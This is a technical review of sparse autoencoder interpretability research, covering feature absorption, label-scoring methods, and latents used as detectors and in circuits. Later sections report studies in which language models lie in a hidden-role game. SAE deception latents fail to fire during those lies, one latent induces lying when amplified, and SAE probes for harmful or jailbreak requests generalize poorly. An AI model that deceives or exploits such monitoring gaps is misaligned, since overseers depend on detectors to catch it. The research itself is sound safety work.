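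SASA's advantage on families is harder to interpret, because scoring a whole group hides any absorption between the six columns inside it. Reducing the groups from six columns to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka score. First-letter absorption, which the test measures on single columns for every design, rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

A separate test did give every design the same number of columns. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the one SASA group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected a family. They then trained a classifier to tell from those activations which member of the family was present. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best of the other designs. The groups therefore retain differences between members that the selected latents of an ordinary SAE often lose. A label such as "month"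 would describe when a group fires, but someone would still have to work out what its six numbers mean.

### Conflicting results for Matryoshka SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's first-letter results for Matryoshka SAEs contradict the earlier studies. They compared Matryoshka and TopK SAEs at three widths and at L0 values of 60, 120 and 240, and the Matryoshka SAE had higher mean absorption in all nine cases. At an L0 of 60 the gap was fairly small, and full absorption was lower in the Matryoshka SAEs. Cao and colleagues found an advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on a nearby layer of the same model, but they tested no L0 above 80 at a similar width, so sparsity may explain part of the disagreement.

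The model may matter as well. In SAEBench, absorption fell as L0 rose, whereas here the Matryoshka score at 24,576 columns rose from 17.9% to 52.1%. SAEBench also gave unusual results on Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 small, possibly because small models represent spelling poorly. The Gemma 2 2B results in favor of Matryoshka SAEs are therefore stronger evidence than the GPT-2 scores against them. SASA's first-letter scores on GPT-2 also need confirmation on a larger model.

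On Mistral-7B, mean first-letter absorption was 25.9% for SASA and 66.1% for a published L1 SAE. But the published SAE was twice as wide and had an L0 of 285, compared with 80 for SASA, so SASA's design may not explain the whole difference.

On concept families, Matryoshka SAEs with 24,576 columns and an L0 of 60 had a mean absorption of 32.0%, compared with 49.2% for TopK SAEs of the same size and L0. At an L0 of 240, Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than TopK SAEs. Scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for TopK at an L0 of 120, so three seeds are too few to rank the ordinary designs on this test.

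### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

A nested loss rewards general latents regardless of how the language model organizes its concepts. A "dog" latent in a Matryoshka SAE might match a feature the model uses, or it might exist only because the first prefix was small. Matryoshka SAEs had the most accurate latents on synthetic data built with a hierarchy, so they can recover a hierarchy that exists. This result doesn't show whether they would also produce a hierarchy from data that has none.

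Suppose four equally common dog breeds never appear together and have directions at right angles, with no shared "dog" direction. A prefix with room for one latent could point it along the average of the four. Ignoring biases, that latent would capture a quarter of each breed's squared length, which adds up to the same total as representing a single breed, so a general "dog" latent has no advantage. But when two features always appear together, one merged latent captures twice as much as a latent for either feature. A general latent that covers mutually exclusive cases is therefore some evidence of a shared direction in the activations. A latent that covers things found in the same texts, such as beaches and sunshine, may be a product of the narrow prefix.

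A shared direction may still not be a separate feature of the model. As in the first-letter test, ablation can't show whether the model stores the letter separately or only as part of the word.

Interventions can at least show that a unit represents something the model uses. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the SASA group in Mistral-7B that best detected month names and removed its subspace from the activations. The probability that the model would name a month next fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other groups' subspaces barely changed it. Adding the group's direction to the activations on prompts where a month was unlikely raised the probability from 5.6% to as much as 78.7%. The model therefore uses this subspace, but the remaining 40.9% suggests that one group doesn't contain all of the model's information about months.

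Another approach keeps only the latents that most affect the model's predictions. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) start with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents. They estimate how much each latent in the smallest prefix affects the model's next-token loss, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total estimated effect. They copy only the encoder directions of these latents into a new SAE, freeze them, train everything else from scratch, and select again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. New SAEs built around these latents scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests.

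In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the sparsity limit. Silencing one doesn't make room for another latent, which removes the usual reason for absorption. But these SAEs can have more active latents than the ones they are compared with, so Martin-Linares and Ling also ran a version with a sparse core. The survival of the 197 latents is weaker evidence than independent rediscovery would be, because each round starts with the encoder directions that the previous round selected. Two series of rounds that started from different SAEs and ended with the same core would be better evidence that those latents belong to the model.

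## Tests of whether a label predicts when a latent fires

When a latent is labeled "dog", a reader may conclude that a text mentions a dog if the latent fires and doesn't if the latent stays inactive. Some redesigned SAEs make the second conclusion safer on average, but anyone who relies on a particular latent still has to check that conclusion, and the usual way of inspecting latents can't test it.

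### Why reading more activating texts doesn't help

If someone reads 50 texts on which the "dog" latent fired, the sample looks the same whether the latent's recall is 99% or 10%. A sample of 50,000 such texts would contain no evidence about recall either. (It does contain evidence about precision, since any text without a dog counts against the label.)

To measure recall, one has to start from the concept: collect texts that mention dogs without looking at the latent, then run the model on them. If the latent misses a share $q$ of such texts, the probability that $n$ independent examples include at least one miss is

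$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

| Share of cases missed | Examples needed for a 95% chance of finding a miss |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a latent misses a small fraction $q$ of the cases its label covers, it takes about $3/q$ examples to have a 95% chance of finding a miss. Sixty examples will probably expose a latent that misses 5% of cases, but exposing one that misses 0.1% takes about 3,000. If all 60 examples activate the latent, we can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 5% of cases.

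The examples have to be independent, and absorption makes this harder because an absorbed latent tends to miss the same word every time. Sixty sentences about poodles are little better than one for finding out whether a "dog" latent misses labradors. It is more useful to work from a list of subtypes, since three sentences for each of 200 breeds would reveal any of those breeds that the latent always misses, even one that accounts for only 0.1% of the dogs in ordinary text.

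Mistakes in collecting the examples also matter more as misses get rarer. If 1% of 3,000 "dog" texts are about hot dogs, they produce about 30 false misses alongside three real ones, and someone has to read all 33 to tell them apart. Rare concepts also require more searching. If one passage in 10,000 mentions the concept, finding 3,000 examples means searching about 30 million passages. The result holds only for the kind of text in the sample. For example, Dorrell's "islands and beaches" latent fired on indentation in Python code.

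### How automated label scores work

Nobody can test labels by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use automated scores. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes a label, a scoring method tests predictions based on it, and the results for individual latents go into an overall score.

The oldest method is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for ordinary neurons and Cunningham and colleagues used for SAE latents. A model predicts the latent's activations from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues developed tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model uses the label to identify which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they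 are the ones on which the latent fires. Embedding scoring converts the label and the passages into vectors and measures whether the label is closer to passages that activate the latent than to passages that don't.

Paulo and colleagues write that detection measures both precision and recall, because it includes passages on which the latent doesn't fire. They are grading the label as a classifier that predicts when the latent fires. If we instead grade the latent as a classifier for what the label describes, precision and recall swap, so the label's precision is the latent's recall. Detection can in principle measure the latent's recall, but only if enough of the inactive passages fit the label.

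Random passages rarely contain text that fits the label but doesn't make the latent fire. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the SAEBench test, in which ten of the 14 passages are random windows of 21 tokens. A judge that always answered "none" would get 10 of the 14 right, or 71%. If 1% of windows fit the label and the latent misses 30% of those, the ten random windows contain 0.03 missed cases on average. Each missed case makes one of the 14 answers wrong, so the misses lower the expected score by about 0.2 percentage points.

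Other tests don't use a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time across 56 latents, where guessing would give 20%, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. This shows that the passages on which a latent fires often have something recognizable in common, but not whether there are similar passages on which it doesn't fire.

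Separate scores for different failures are more informative than a single score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) uses four. Clarity measures whether texts that a language model writes from the label activate the latent more strongly than random texts do. For responsiveness and purity, a language model rates how well natural texts fit the label. Responsiveness compares activations on texts that fit with activations on texts that don't, and purity measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit. Faithfulness measures whether changing the latent's activation makes the model being studied write more about the concept.

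| Test | Texts | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strongest activations and random texts | Precision |
| Detection | Activating and random texts | Precision |
| Fuzzing | Texts with right or wrong tokens marked | Precision for individual tokens |
| Odd one out | Four activating texts and one other | Whether the firings have something in common |
| Purity | Natural texts, rated against the label | Precision |
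| Clarity | New texts written from the label | Recall |

In one of their examples, a unit labeled "belt" responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the unit contain the word, but clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the unit.

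### Scoring well without reading the label

Even as a measure of precision, a score needs a baseline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for SAE latents. Most of the activating passages there are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. A rule can exploit this pattern by ignoring the label and answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked.

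Chen measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that get a "yes" and the share of inactive passages that get a "no". For 500 latents in a GPT-2 small SAE, the rule reached 0.979, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969.

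This doesn't mean the language models ignored the labels. In the few passages where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake. Chen also tested a commercial scoring model on natural text without this shortcut. The average correlation between its predictions and the actual activations was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other latents. So labels carry information about when latents fire, but a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without the score of the best label-free rule, which Chen recommends reporting alongside it.

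### Feature sensitivity

A test that writes texts from a label can fail because the label is wrong or because the latent misses cases. To avoid mixing the two, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left the label out:

1. They collected 15 passages that activate the latent, ten with the strongest activations and five from a sample weighted by strength. Each passage includes up to ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
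2. They gave the passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They ran the studied model on the new texts and counted how many activated the latent.

A latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions for writing those texts made them less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

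The main test used a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with a SAEBench label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was 0.24. A score of 0.9 means at least 13 correct answers out of 14, so a latent can have a nearly perfect label score and still miss most texts like its own examples.

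Tian and colleagues checked whether generated texts had failed to activate a latent because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. People compared texts with the latent's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Poor imitation therefore does not explain most of these failures, at least for latents with high label scores, the only ones checked.

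Sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, and those with a million averaged between 0.85 and 0.87, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At the same width, SAEs with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity. Both trends remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire. In a separate comparison, sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs.

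These trends match those for absorption in the first-letter test, and Tian and colleagues describe absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity. They didn't test how many of the misses were caused by absorption. Their method could easily overlook it, because the examples are all texts on which the latent fired. If a "dog" latent never fires on labradors, none of its 15 examples contains a labrador, and a model writing similar texts may not mention one. They describe their method as a test against a perfect label that covers only texts like the examples. It is therefore better at finding unpredictable misses among such texts than at finding whole subtypes that the latent excludes.

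Ten texts are too few to judge one latent precisely, since a latent that misses 5% of cases would still fire on all ten about 60% of the time. The averages are much more reliable. The study also covers only latents that fire fairly often and still fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These criteria excluded 51% of the latents in the SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million, so the comparison between widths may not hold for the excluded latents.

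### Labels that are too broad

When a latent doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Gemma 2 9B latent that Neuronpedia labels as coding syntax and web development. The latent's activation is zero on a text about HTML templates, which fits that label. The latent seems to respond to the programming language Dart. A text about Dart's libraries gave it an activation of 135.5, well above the highest value on record.

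SAEExplainer is a language model that reads a latent's decoder direction and writes a label. Its developers first trained it on existing labels. They then had it propose several labels for each latent, had another model write texts based on each label, and measured how strongly those texts activated the latent. Finally, they trained SAEExplainer to prefer labels whose texts strongly activated the latent.

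The table compares how often texts written from different labels activated the latent, at two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

| Source of the labels | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 21% | 28% |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 39% | 49% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 55% |

Changing only the label removed about a third of the failures, so the default labels caused many of the apparent misses. Most of the improvement came from having a stronger model write labels in the usual way. The remaining failures could have other causes, or the new labels could still be too broad.

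The training method could instead make labels too narrow. It rewards the strongest activation that a label's texts produce, so a label that names one reliable trigger scores well even if the latent also fires on much else. SAEExplainer's label for the Dart latent, for example, mentions a particular file and a particular class. Such a label can have high recall and low precision. However, SAEExplainer also beat the default labels on a separate score for how well labels capture activating inputs, by 77% to 63% and 84% to 70%, so its improvement didn't come only from narrower labels.

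A label can also name the right topic but the wrong position in the text. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next and makes the model produce such words. Someone who labeled it "reputation" and tested it on the word itself might record many misses, even though the latent behaved consistently.

Reading labels one at a time doesn't always reveal a problem. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows similar latents side by side. Three researchers used it on 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, and one noticed that latent 13143 fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", where latent 13256 fires. Each label looked accurate for its own latent. This looks like another case of the pattern found with "short", but confirming absorption would require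 checking whether the "state" latent's decoder column contains the direction for "sta".

The researchers sorted some of the latents into categories by hand and used a classifier to sort the rest. They judged between 45% and 51% to have good labels. Most of the others, between 43% and 46% of the total, fired on texts with no clear pattern. In a smaller group, the label missed something the texts shared, either a surface pattern such as a word ending or a context such as a topic. A label that names a word but leaves out its context is too broad and will seem to have low recall.

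Arbitrary splits like the one at "state" were rare, with 57, 18 and 42 latents in the three researchers' results. These counts are weak evidence that absorption is rare, partly because the tool by default showed only pairs whose decoder columns had a similarity of at least 0.40. The "short" latent had a similarity of 0.12 to the probe for S, so the tool probably would not have shown a pair like that. The classifier's labels also agreed poorly with a later, more careful review. The researchers saw only texts on which the latents had fired, and one of them asked for a way to enter new text and see whether a latent fires.

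### What one adjective changes

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested latents by changing a sentence slightly. They compared sentences like "This is a shovel." and "This is a yellow shovel." A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents active on "shovel" to stay active while a few new ones join them. If $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun without an adjective and $F_1$ is the set with one, the share lost is

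$$R = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_1|}{|F_0|}.$$

The numerator counts the latents in $F_0$ that are missing from $F_1$. Across 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives, the share of latents lost was typically between 20% and 60%. The first adjective had the largest effect, and losses were greater in deeper layers. Results were similar for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. But in SAEs trained on synthetic data with independent features, combining two features mostly preserved the latents that each one activated alone.

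Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause. All the Gemma SAEs in the study are Matryoshka SAEs, whose design should reduce absorption, but their losses followed much the same trends as those of the other SAEs. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the other SAEs belong to different language models, Matryoshka training doesn't eliminate absorption, and the study didn't measure absorption directly.

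The theory of absorption gives a better reason to agree with them. For another latent to absorb "shovel", it would have to fire on "yellow shovel" and include the shovel direction in its decoder column. A dictionary has room for only the most useful combinations, and "yellow shovel" is surely too rare to be included. A broader latent, perhaps one for colored objects, couldn't include the directions of all the objects it covers. Absorption may occur in common phrases, but it is unlikely to account for half of the active latents across so many pairs of words.

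Interference between overlapping directions doesn't fully explain the losses either. Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of latent directions to the activation vectors. In some layers of the Gemma models, this switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did, but the losses didn't increase with depth as they did with real adjectives.

Two further measurements give some idea of what happened to the lost latents. Many had been active at an earlier layer, about 60% of them in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model. The model may have represented the property at the noun and later stopped doing so, in which case the latent was right to switch off. (This test applied each SAE to layers it wasn't trained on, where its latents are less reliable.)

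The other measurement was the pre-activation, the number the encoder computes before it applies the threshold. For about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier, it was close to zero at the noun, and it was strongly negative for few of them. Values near zero are compatible with absorption, because full absorption in the two-feature calculation brings the parent's pre-activation to exactly zero. They could also mean that nothing was actively suppressing the latents. In Mistral, almost all the lost latents had clearly negative pre-activations, so the pattern isn't universal.

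The share of lost latents is also not a rate of wrong labels, because some latents should switch off when an adjective is added, such as a latent for nouns that directly follow "a". Lost latents had only slightly lower label scores than those that stayed active. To count errors, one would have to check only the latents whose labels still apply to "yellow shovel".

### Four reasons a latent may not fire

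Once someone has found a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the latent, there are at least four possible explanations. The useful checks are whether a linear probe detects the concept in the activation vector, and whether the SAE's reconstruction still contains the concept's direction:

| Cause | Does a probe detect the concept? | Is its direction in the reconstruction? | Deciding test |
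|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept there | No | No | Probe other tokens and layers |
| The threshold is too high | Yes | Little or none of it | Lower the threshold |
| Absorption | Yes | Yes, through a more specific latent | Ablate that latent |
| The label is too broad | Usually | Usually, through other latents | Narrow the label and test it on new texts |

The language models in these studies process text from left to right, so in "the bank of the river", nothing the model computes at "bank" can depend on "river". A judge who reads the whole phrase might still expect a "river bank" latent to fire at "bank". A probe for this meaning would also fail at "bank", but it might succeed at "river". Probes can also fail because they had too few training examples or because the model represents the concept in a way that a linear classifier can't read. It therefore helps to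 check whether the model's answers reflect the information.

If a latent misses cases because its threshold is too high, its pre-activation on those cases is above zero but below the threshold. No other latent makes up for the loss, so the concept's direction remains in the reconstruction error. Lowering the threshold should make the latent fire on the missed cases, but it may also make the latent fire on unrelated texts, because a weak signal can look like interference from overlapping features. If it does, there may be no threshold that gives both high precision and high recall. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold, so a latent can miss a case because $K$ others were stronger. Increasing $K$ tests for that.

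Under absorption, another latent supplies the concept's direction. Ablating that latent can confirm this, as it did for "short". Partial absorption can look like a threshold problem because the parent latent's pre-activation may be above zero but below the cutoff. Lowering the threshold would make the parent fire, but still more weakly than it should, so one also has to check the reconstruction.

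A label that is too broad is the cause most easily confused with absorption. Suppose the Dart latent is labelled "programming". On a text about HTML, the latent is inactive, but a probe for programming succeeds and other latents supply the general programming direction. An absorption score based on that label might count this as absorption. The two cases differ in the inactive latent. An absorbed "starts with S" latent still has a decoder column that points towards the general concept, and it fires on most cases of that concept. The Dart latent's decoder column should match a probe for Dart better than a probe for programming, and the label "Dart" should predict when the latent fires on new texts.

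Narrowing the label doesn't by itself rule out absorption. The label "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" might predict perfectly when latent 13143 fires, but the exception is unrelated to the pattern the other words share. The exception would make sense only to someone who knew that the dictionary also contained a latent for "state".

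## Results when labeled latents are used as detectors and in circuits

When a latent fails to fire where it should, the harm depends on the task. A monitor for dangerous requests needs high recall, because nobody checks the requests it misses. Someone browsing latents to learn what a model represents can tolerate many misses. Since 2025, several groups have tried latents on practical tasks, often with disappointing results. Few of these studies looked for absorption, and some of their failures have simpler explanations.

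### Detectors compared with linear probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and recorded its activation vector at the last token. They trained ordinary probes on the whole vector and SAE probes on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. This method selects latents by their activations, so it doesn't depend on whether the latents' labels are accurate.

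They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For a single latent that never fires on "no" examples and has recall $r$, ties count as half, so

$$\text{AUC} = r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A latent that misses 30% of cases can therefore still have an AUC of 0.85.

The team picked the best method for each task on validation data, as a practitioner would, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. They chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse. Including them also gave no average benefit when training examples were few or one class was rare. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes also showed no advantage when training labels were randomly flipped.

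SAE probes had looked better in some early results. They beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of tasks when they could use latents from every token in the text, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. The follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising gains disappeared after a serious search for a better baseline.

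SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. One of the eight tests of this involved detecting the phrase "living room", with French texts as the unfamiliar data. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. If it never fired on texts without the phrase, that would be a drop in recall from 98% to 28%. When Kantamneni and colleagues then tried translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

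The simplest explanation is that "mentions of living rooms" is too broad a label for a latent that mostly detects an English phrase. Absorption is also possible, if a latent for the French phrase includes the general "living room" direction. Nobody checked for such a latent, so this example can't be counted as absorption.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a concept with more practical importance, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new innocent tasks.

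A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but on the unfamiliar set it did clearly worse than the linear probe. Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

Absorption could produce this pattern. Suppose the general "harmful request" latent does not activate on requests about poisons or computer viruses, which have their own latents. If a sparse probe is trained on requests about poisons but not viruses, it will learn to use the poison latent but not the virus latent. It will therefore miss requests about viruses, whereas a linear probe can detect the general direction in both kinds of request.

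Absorption probably isn't the whole explanation. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes should work well under absorption, because the general direction is still in the reconstruction. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, using reconstructions lowered the AUC by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set. At least part of the problem is therefore probably information that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which no choice of latents would recover.

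Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the SAE may represent the relevant concepts badly. They add that a sparse probe may be as likely to pick latents for accidental patterns in the training data as latents for the concept itself. They suspect a mixture of causes, and partly because of these results, they gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

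Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded about SAEs themselves from these results. In an online discussion, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts. Marks is right that a failed detector doesn't prove the dictionary wrong, but the linear probe is still the better choice for someone who needs a detector and has labeled examples.

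### Deception labels while models lie

Those studies used labeled examples to choose latents. A user without examples would have to search the latents' labels, as *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) did when looking for latents related to lying.

One study placed 38 models in the sixth round of a game about secret factions. The model is the hidden leader of one side, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. An honest answer would probably lose the game, and the prompt instructs the model to care only about winning. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few games.

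For a Gemma 2 model, the team searched a Gemma Scope dictionary for labels containing words like "deception" and "dishonesty", then checked whether those latents fired during lies:

| Label | Activity during most lies |
|---|---|
| "secrecy in interactions" | active |
| "deception and betrayal" | inactive |
| "deception and manipulation" | inactive |
| "falsehoods in political speech" | inactive |
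| "misinformation in news contexts" | inactive |

One possible explanation is that a latent labeled "deception" detects the topic, while the user expects it to detect the act. A latent that fires on texts about deception, such as stories of betrayal or news about fraud, could reasonably get that label. But a player who falsely says "I am a Liberal" is deceiving others without talking about deception.

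Testing for absorption would first require a probe that separates lies from honest statements, preferably in the same game, and DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't train one. They suggest that the labels are inaccurate or that lying depends on computation spread over many parts of the model. The latents may also respond to the topic of lying rather than the act. This seems more likely than absorption, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

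The one active latent, "secrecy in interactions", is also hard to interpret. Secrecy comes up constantly in a game about hidden identities, so the latent might fire just as often when the player tells the truth. Without honest answers for comparison, its activity doesn't show that it detects lies.

The team also tried to stop the lying by adjusting more than 100 latents in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. Turning down latents with deception labels did not make the model honest, whereas turning down a latent for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. If the deception latents were already inactive, turning them down would change nothing, so these failures may come from the same problem. Turning a latent up is more informative because it adds the latent's direction even where the latent was inactive. One latent, labeled "People falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie on prompts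 where it otherwise didn't.

A second experiment used all the SAE activations, not just those of latents chosen by label. The activations separated responses that carried out an illegal insider trade from refusals. However, the most useful latents included ones for trading transactions and for quantity fields in structured data. These could reflect the contents of a trade order, which includes quantities whether or not anyone is lying.

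*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares ordinary activations with SAE activations as inputs to lie detectors for Gemma 2 27B. At the one layer tested, SAE activations gave no clear improvement overall, though they helped some detectors when the lies occurred under pressure to cause harm. This suggests that the latents as a group preserved much of the information about lying. A dictionary may therefore contain that information even when the latents whose labels mention deception do not activate.

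The labels in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) show how widely such a concept can be spread across latents. A transcoder is like an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. A latent for "Obscuring information" occurred in 95 of 100 cases, one for "secrets/confidentiality" in 86 and one for "hiding or concealing" in 63. In layer 4 alone, three latents are labeled "secret". Anyone who tested only one could easily underestimate how much the model represents secrecy there.

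### Weak effects in circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that together perform a task. To find one, researchers estimate how much each latent affects later latents and the output, then discard weak connections. If splitting divides a concept's effect among many latents, this procedure can discard all of them.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out the arithmetic for attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector for one token and key vectors for that token and earlier ones. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

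Suppose a single latent has a decoder direction $x$ and produces a query with score $s$ for some key. In a wider dictionary, two latents with decoder directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$ might fire together to produce the same vector. Measured separately, they score

$$\alpha s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\alpha)s.$$

Softmax magnifies the difference. If one key has a score of 14 and 16,383 others have a score of 0, the first key gets 98.7% of the attention. If the query latent splits into two equal halves, each half alone gives that key a score of 7 and 6.3% of the attention. Neither half looks important, although together they have the same effect as the original latent.

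Keys can split too. Before softmax, the score in the model is roughly a sum over all pairs of active latents,

$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \sum_j z_i z_j s_{ij},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the activations of latents at the query and key tokens, and $s_{ij}$ is the score for that pair. If three latents share the query concept equally and four share the key concept, there are 12 pairs, each contributing about 8% of the total.

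Liu and Deng found that 53.8% of latents in Gemma 2 9B were query specialists, compared with 9.8% in Llama 3.1 8B. They call a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring keys receive more than 95% of its attention. They suggest splitting as a possible reason for the difference, since the Llama dictionary was twice as wide and its latents may have split more. But each latent's attention was also divided among twice as many keys, which by itself makes the 95% threshold harder to reach. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and SAEs of different widths on the same model would be a better test.

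Applying the derivation to their measurements is also a problem because it leaves out normalization. The actual method rescales each decoder direction before calculating its score, so two latents that differ only in length would score the same. Rescaling does not remove dilution if the latents point in different directions. For a head that responds only to a general feature, a latent whose direction has a similarity of 0.71 to that feature gets 71% of the full score. At the 0.12 similarity found for the "short" latent, it would get 12%.

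Even then, a latent with a low score may have a large effect. An analysis of weights alone leaves out activation strength, so it could rank a strongly firing latent like the one for "short" far too low.

When a "math" latent splits into "algebra" and "geometry" latents that fire on different texts, each can have the original's full effect where it fires. Its average effect across all math texts is smaller because it fires on only some of them. If the original splits into five equally common latents like these, removing one affects only a fifth of the cases.

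Researchers often handle feature splitting by grouping related latents by hand. In an attribution graph, each node is an active latent, and the links show how much one latent contributes to another or to the output. Suppose ten latents for the same city each contribute 4% to an answer, and the researcher discards every node below 5%. The graph then omits the city's latents, even though they contribute 40% in total. Merging the ten into one node before applying the cutoff keeps the city in the graph.

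In the discussion with Marks, another participant welcomed recent work that accepts some manual adjustment of this kind, arguing that the latents aren't a "true basis" for the model anyway. However, a researcher who expects to find a certain concept may group whatever latents fit it. One way to check for this is to ablate the whole group and compare the effect with that of ablating other groups of similar size and strength.

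Grouping by label also works better for splitting than for absorption, since nobody looking for latents about first letters would include one labeled "short".

### Edits that miss the absorbed cases

Some researchers switch latents off to remove a concept from a model's processing. If the general latent is already inactive on an input, switching it off does not change how the model processes that input, and the specific latent still adds the general concept's direction.

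A common form of this edit changes the activation vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, z\, d,$$

where $z$ is the latent's activation and $d$ its decoder direction. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the latent's contribution, and $\alpha = -2$ subtracts it twice. The table shows how much of a general feature remains if the activation vector contained one unit of it. The middle row uses the proportions from the synthetic experiment on partial absorption, where the general latent supplied 0.22 of the unit.

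| Case | After $\alpha = -1$ | After $\alpha = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 0 | −1 |
| Partial absorption | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 1 |

A stronger edit therefore overshoots on ordinary cases before it removes the feature from partly absorbed ones, and no value of $\alpha$ helps with full absorption. Switching off the specific latent as well removes whatever else it represents, such as the meaning of "short". Another option is to find the general direction with a probe and remove it from every activation vector. This avoids both problems but requires labeled examples.

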